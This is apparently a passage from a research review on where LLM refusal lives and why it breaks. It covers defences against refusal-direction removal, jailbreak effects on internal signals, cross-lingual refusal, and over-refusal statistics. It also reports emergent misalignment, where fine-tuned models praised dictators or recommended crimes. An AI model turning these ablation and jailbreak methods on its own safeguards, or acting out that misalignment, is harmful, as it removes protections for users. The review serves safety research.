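| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 | 131 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 221 | 142 | 7 |

Much of this improvement may not come from disabling neurons. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain fine-tuning and with versions of the method that used only one of the two kinds of disruption. These models answered 21 to 38 questions after the removal, compared with 9 for the full method and 279 for the original model. The full method therefore reduced the number of harmful answers by 270, while each of the simpler methods reduced it by at least 241.

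A repeated search gives better evidence that refusal had spread. Xie and colleagues repeatedly located and removed the most important neurons in Qwen2.5-7B until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the trained model. In a related test, the trained model lost 10,191 neurons over three rounds and still answered only 39 of the 313 questions, so the fixed amount must be well short of a collapse in refusal.

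The additional neurons gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection when the researchers removed its refusal direction instead. The trained model answered 289 questions, compared with 299 for the original. This looks like Case C, where many more neurons can produce the refusal signal but it still passes through a single bottleneck. In Llama-3.2-3B, the training reduced the number of questions answered from 133 to 17. Some of that model's refusals may now bypass the direction, or the usual method may no longer find the direction that controls refusal.

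Over-refusal rose only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 4.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 3.6%, up from 3.2%. Scores on science and school mathematics tests didn't fall in any of the seven models.

The outcome depends on how many neurons the researchers disable during training. With 1,000 disabled, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers after its safety neurons were removed, but it also answered only 32.5% of harmless prompts. This version would have ranked best if judged only by the number of harmful answers. Xie and colleagues compared several settings on this model before recommending 8,000, so this model's results may be somewhat better than a new model's.

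### Updating the list of neurons during training

Gao and colleagues' NeuronGuard protects a model while a developer fine-tunes it for another task, such as classifying film reviews. Every 200 steps, the method trains simple classifiers on each layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. It then selects the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. The method trains the model to refuse both with and without these neurons, and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs in the two conditions.

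Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews and then removed its safety neurons. The model gave harmful answers to 89% of test prompts without NeuronGuard and 4% with it. The rate was 29% when they kept the initial list of neurons throughout training. This suggests that refusal shifts to other neurons during training, so a method has to track which neurons are involved.

Disabling the key neurons during refusal training wasn't enough without the penalty. It left the figure at 78%, compared with 71% after ordinary refusal training. The 71% is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' result, where plain fine-tuning left at most 38 of 313 questions answered (12%). The two groups used different data, updated different parts of the network and chose the neurons to remove in different ways, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

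NeuronGuard also remained effective when an attacker repeated the search. After five rounds of finding and removing safety neurons, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers on 9% of prompts with the defence and 83% without it. When the search used more flexible classifiers, the rates were 5% with the defence and 75% without it.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether NeuronGuard withstands removal of the refusal direction. It might offer little protection, because it trains every refusal towards one fixed template, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The first-word targets then have a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible value. If Labunets is right about the effect of repeated openings, NeuronGuard could spread refusal over many neurons while leaving it concentrated along one direction.

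Accuracy on the model's other task fell by varying amounts. In Llama, it fell from 93% to 92% on film reviews and from 65% to 62% on school mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 65% to 58%. These scores are weak evidence about over-refusal, because the models had trained on the same tasks. Gao and colleagues use harmless requests from outside the chosen task only to find safety neurons, so the training doesn't directly reward the model for answering such requests.

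The paper also proves that NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the success of neuron-level attacks, but the proof doesn't describe redundancy. It assumes that an attacker needs to exploit only one safety neuron, and can exploit each one independently with probability α. With s neurons available, the attacker's chance is:

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If α is 0.1, the attacker has a 65% chance of success when there are ten neurons and a 19% chance when there are two. NeuronGuard lowers the bound by leaving fewer of the original safety neurons available. Under the same assumption, spreading refusal over more neurons would make an attack easier. If the neurons were backups for one another, the attacker would have to disable all of them.

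### Training with the direction suppressed

Training a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed would address the bottleneck more directly. Lei Yu and colleagues proposed such a method in their 2024 paper, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. As Labunets notes, they found that removing the direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to a model's safety. A model that learns to refuse despite this change should also resist milder ones.

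Such training may give the model a second refusal signal as a backup, or it may only rotate the existing signal so that removing the old direction no longer removes it. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by extracting the direction again after training. If the signal has only moved, removing the new direction will stop the refusals, whereas a model with a backup will keep refusing until both signals are removed.

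### Refusals that explain themselves

In 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed longer, explanatory refusals as another defence against removing the refusal direction. An explanation has to fit the request, so these refusals could make training examples more varied than stock apologies do.

Work on over-refusal suggests that this variety needn't make a model more cautious. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split example refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons after it. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered, with results from two test sets in each cell. The harmless prompts are ones that sound dangerous.

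| Refusals used in training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Stock statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Moving the stock statement from the beginning to the end was enough to reduce over-refusal considerably. The model trained on stock statements followed by reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Kim and Kim think that stock statements teach a model to react to superficial cues such as "blow up". Dropping the statements slightly increased harmful answers on one of the two harmful test sets.

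If Labunets's account is right, training on reasons that name the requested act should also spread refusal over more directions, as long as the reasons begin with different words. But many explanations could still start with a phrase such as "It is illegal", which would concentrate refusal in fewer directions again. Testing this would require training models on each kind of refusal and then removing directions from them.

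### Building safety into pretraining

Developers can also train a model for safety during pretraining, before it learns to chat. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, that differ in their pretraining data. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for removing the refusal direction.) The most basic safety measure was to keep only text that a classifier labeled safe. Other versions added unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags that mark harmful content, example refusals, or all of these.

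The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing one direction. The version with every measure refused most harmful prompts both times, and its refusal rate changed least. The version with only safe and rewritten text initially refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but answered many of them after the removal. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout.

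Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining measures spreads safety cues through the model, but they inferred this from the model's refusals and didn't measure how its activations were arranged. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to undo, although they didn't test a version trained that way. Adding example refusals to the safe and rewritten text made the model more resistant.

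The removal itself may have been weak. Before looking for the direction of greatest variation, the researchers took the activations for harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted each group's own average. This erases the difference between the two averages, which the usual method uses as the refusal direction. The procedure still reduced refusals in several models, including Llama-3.3. It had no effect on Qwen3-14B, but Winninger also found that this model kept nearly all its refusals after losing one direction.

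Agnihotri and colleagues computed a new direction for each version of SmolLM2, but they didn't search for a second one after removing the first. The combined version may therefore have several refusal signals, or one that this procedure misses.

### Hiding the signal instead of spreading it

A defence can pass a removal test without giving the model any backups if it makes the refusal direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) does this deliberately by editing the weights that write to the residual stream, so that they write a small random pattern, or alias, in place of the usual refusal signal. It then edits the weights that read the stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. The model refuses as before, but the average difference between harmful and harmless activations should reveal less about how.

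After these edits, Truong applied the usual extraction method again and removed the direction it found. Higher refusal scores in the table mean a stronger tendency to refuse.

| Model | Version | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | With aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 7.1 | −16.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 |

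The Gemma result is more informative because removal affected the original Gemma much more than the original Llama. Aliases prevented most of the drop in Gemma, though the score still fell below zero. They also considerably damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its score fell from 56.2% to 33.6% on a school mathematics test and from 74.1% to 69.3% on a general knowledge test. Llama lost only 1.4 points on the first test and 0.35 on the second.

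Aliases disguise the shared signal in Case C without adding another, so an opponent who finds it could still end the refusals by removing it. Truong acknowledges that the method doesn't strengthen refusal, and leaves open whether repeated searches or nonlinear classifiers could find the alias. Developers would also have to apply the edits before releasing a model, because anyone who already has the original weights can ignore the protected version.

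## Whether overlapping safeguards fail together

Backups protect a decision only to the extent that they fail independently. An airliner's second engine can keep it flying if a fan blade breaks in the first, but contaminated fuel can stop both. Similarly, a model with several refusal signals could lose all of them to one prompt or one round of training.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear safety systems. The model divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, then:

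chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has three safeguards, and each fails on 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of requests. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that makes every safeguard fail, all three fail together on 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2%, of requests, which is 20 times as many. Adding safeguards would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat all of them on 2% of requests, even if there were ten. Halving the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause would lower the joint failure rate to about 1%.

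Building safeguards separately doesn't make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran them all on a million test inputs. The programs were individually reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict. On two inputs, eight programs failed. A later analysis found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made unrelated mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

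Components that share no parts and make unrelated mistakes can still fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in a 1985 theory of correlated failures. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each of three safeguards independently misses half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each safeguard then fails on 10% of harmful requests, but all three fail together on 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, which is slightly worse than in the example with a shared cause.

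Safeguards can fail together through a common mechanism, when one change disables something that several of them depend on, or because separate faults lead to the same behavior. *Behind Harmful Compliance*, a 2026 study of models made compliant in different ways, likewise treats whether the models behave similarly and whether they changed similarly inside as separate questions. The best evidence of a common mechanism is that an intervention that causes or repairs one failure also causes or repairs another.

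The calculations above also assume that requests arrive at random. A person trying to defeat the safeguards will look for requests on which all of them fail, so shared weaknesses matter more than you would expect from the average rates.

### Adversarial prompts and the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied how a jailbreak affects the activations inside Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one unaltered, with adversarial text added, and with random text of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when random text was added, but adversarial text reduced the alignment to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

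The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the adversarial text was present, they attended mainly to it, and their contributions to the refusal direction fell sharply. This is evidence of a common mechanism. All eight heads depend on attending to the instruction, so one change can weaken them together, which limits how well they can back each other up.

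The analysis covers only one model and one adversarial text. It includes only heads selected for their contribution to the known refusal direction, so it would miss any head that supports refusal in another way. It also doesn't test whether restoring the heads' normal attention brings the refusals back. That result would show that the loss of these heads caused the failure.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that adversarial prompts make a model's activations less similar to the refusal direction. But Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial text hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still recognize harm when it no longer refuses.

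### Attacks with different internal effects

*HARC* compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring harmfulness and refusal signals in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The successful attacks did not all suppress the same signal, so defending any one signal may not stop all of them.

| Successful attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
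|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Second kind | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Third kind | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

All three attacks led to harmful answers, but they affected the prompt differently. A backup that responds to the harm signal could catch the first kind of attack and miss the others.

The second kind is the most surprising, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. This conflicts with the paper's own summary, in which successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. The choice of layer may explain this. The measurements come from layer 27 of 32. That layer is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their search, so the refusal signal there may partly reflect a refusal's opening words. *HARC* chose layers where harm and refusal are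 most distinct. At layer 12 the two directions nearly coincide, so the same attacks would be harder to tell apart.

The harm signal returns during the reply, so a safeguard that acts on the reply could detect harm that the model missed in the prompt. This may reduce shared failures. *HARC*'s training method couples the two signals in both prompts and replies. It reduced the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

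Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a much wider range of attacks. They ran 10,800 attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 types of attack, on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained classifiers to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token whether an attack would succeed. On types of attack included in the training data, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

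The classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attack types and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted type was mostly below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than chance. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

Another explanation is that the classifiers had learned to recognize attack types. Success rates varied widely by type. In the Mistral model, the median was 26%, but one type succeeded more than 90% of the time. A classifier could therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying the type. It would then fail on a new type even if every attack eventually suppressed the same refusal signal.

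Kirch and colleagues also used the classifiers to steer the models. Steering in one direction nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests, and steering in the other reduced it. This shows that the features the classifiers found can affect compliance, but not that different attacks depend on different features. To show that, the researchers would need to suppress the features associated with one type of attack and find that other types still work.

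*NeuroBreak* (2025) presents a visual tool for inspecting safety neurons. An expert who used it to compare attacks concluded that some families of attacks share a failure pathway while one follows a distinct path. This is one expert's reading of the neuron patterns, but a mix of shared and separate pathways fits the *HARC* results better than either a single mechanism or a separate one for every attack.

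### One refusal direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's refusals in different languages depend on much the same signal rather than on separate safeguards. They translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, computed the refusal direction from the English versions and removed it from models in the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. The models then answered many more of the 572 harmful test requests in every language.

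Refusal directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also worked. In three models, removing any one of them made the model answer close to 90% or more of harmful requests in every language in which it normally refuses. This is strong evidence that refusals in these languages rely on a common mechanism. A fault in that mechanism would disable refusals in all of them.

Refusal can still fail in one language and work in another. Before any intervention, the three models answered 57 to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4 to 10% in English. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the models' activations often separate harmful requests from harmless ones poorly in languages other than English. In those cases, the refusal mechanism may be intact but receive too weak a signal.

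Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for training language models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered in English and Belarusian after she removed a refusal direction computed from each language.

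| Source of the removed direction | English requests answered | Belarusian requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 5% | 25% |
| English | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | at least 90% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested. The Belarusian results don't fully support this, because removing the Tajik direction reduced the model's refusal rate on Belarusian requests from 75% to 28%.

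A noisy estimate of the shared refusal direction could produce the weaker transfer in the table, so the results don't show that Bashkir and Tajik have their own refusal mechanisms. The model already answered 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so there were few refusals from which to compute a direction. Its activations also barely separated harmful from harmless requests in these languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05.

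Better evidence comes from adding the English direction, which reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the shared mechanism can produce refusals in these languages, even though harmful requests written in them rarely activate it strongly enough.

Ifebi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 18 languages and three models. Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most resources and over 70% in those with few. In most of the failures, too little of the harm signal lay along the refusal direction, and in the languages with the fewest resources the harm signal itself was also weak. They found no language in which the model formed an adequate harm signal and then suppressed the refusal.

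Ifebi and colleagues also tested whether a cone of five refusal directions fitted to English carries over to other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests by 9.7 units in English and by an average of 5.3 in the other languages. The second direction averaged −0.9 in the other languages. They conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. If so, the extra directions would be poor backups outside English.

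Their method may have favored this result. They started the first direction from the average difference between refused and answered requests, and kept the others at right angles to it. A direction at right angles to the difference between two averages can't separate those averages. If the first direction captured most of the difference in English, the later ones would capture little of it in any language where the difference points the same way. The researchers also measured only separation in the activations, and didn't remove the later directions to see whether refusals changed.

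### Narrow training that shifts many values

Training can also change many value-laden decisions at once. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

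The failures could share a mechanism, or the training could have changed many separate parts of the model. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction extracted from one model also reduced misalignment in others.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on their test questions and steered the model with each one. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity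 also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the datasets they tried, which included code, health, law and car maintenance.

The toxic persona feature could both cause and repair failures that came from different training data, which is evidence of a common mechanism. But nine other features also had strong effects, many of them related to sarcasm or fiction, and different datasets activated different combinations. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. The models trained on insecure code differed most from the rest, both in which features were active and in how they misbehaved.

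OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become less active during this training. Reactivating certain ones can restore good behavior, but suppressing many of the same features in the original model does little to make it misaligned. Those features are thus enough to support good behavior but not necessary for it, as one would expect of backups. Alternatively, the added activity might just offset the misaligned features and contribute little to ordinary good behavior.

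The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open models, misalignment training strengthens features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakens features related to safety. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers.

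Models can share a direction without sharing the components that produce it, since different attention heads could write the same signal. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore ranked 368 heads in each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B by how much they moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with outputs from the original model.

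| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

When Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one version into another, the copied outputs had 59 to 119% of the effect that the second version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The three versions thus fail partly through the same components. However, they all started from the same model and learned from similar kinds of bad advice, and the test used only nine prompts. The remaining misaligned answers must have had some other source.

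Nadaf tested whether the shared mechanism exists before the harmful training. He compared the original Qwen2.5-14B's activations on the same text when it was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The differences defined four directions for each of four topics, and the directions for different topics overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random directions. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

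When Nadaf kept these directions out of the activations throughout the harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other topics. The result from adding the directions is therefore stronger evidence. Editing the weights after training didn't work. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the signal re-formed in the part of the activations that Nadaf had cleared, so a harmful tendency can evidently be robust to editing too.

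*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found limits to the shared mechanism. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The direction from insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. If both models had failed through one shared direction, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

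These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that one feature separates all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The two groups studied different models, but their methods may also explain the difference. A direction computed from average activations can mix misalignment with the format of the answers, whereas an SAE may put the two into separate features. Data format does matter. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

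They also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when a question's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A single value of β would therefore be misleading here, because two value-laden decisions are more likely to fail together if both involve questions close to the training data.

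Superficial properties of the data can also make the shift look either more stable or less stable than it is. Miles Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to nearly normal behavior with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of training responses. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. How easily a shared failure can be repaired is therefore less certain than the early results suggested.

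### Uneven failure across subject areas

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) report in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that weakening refusal in 24 open models reduced refusal rates by an average of 22.3 percentage points for misinformation but only 8.2 points for copyright. If all refusals depended on one signal, we might expect a fault in it to weaken them equally.

A fault in a single shared mechanism can reduce refusals more in some areas than in others. Suppose a model refuses when a shared signal reaches 3, and the signal is typically 8 for requests about weapons and 4 for requests about misinformation. A fault that halves the signal leaves it at 4 for weapons, which is still enough for a refusal, and at 2 for misinformation, which is too low. The starting refusal rate also limits the loss, because a rate of 50% can't fall by more than 50 percentage points.

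Two faults with opposite effects would be better evidence of separate mechanisms. If one fault in a model mainly weakened refusals about misinformation and another mainly weakened refusals about copyright, a single signal with a different margin for each topic couldn't explain both, because the topic with the smaller margin should always fail first.
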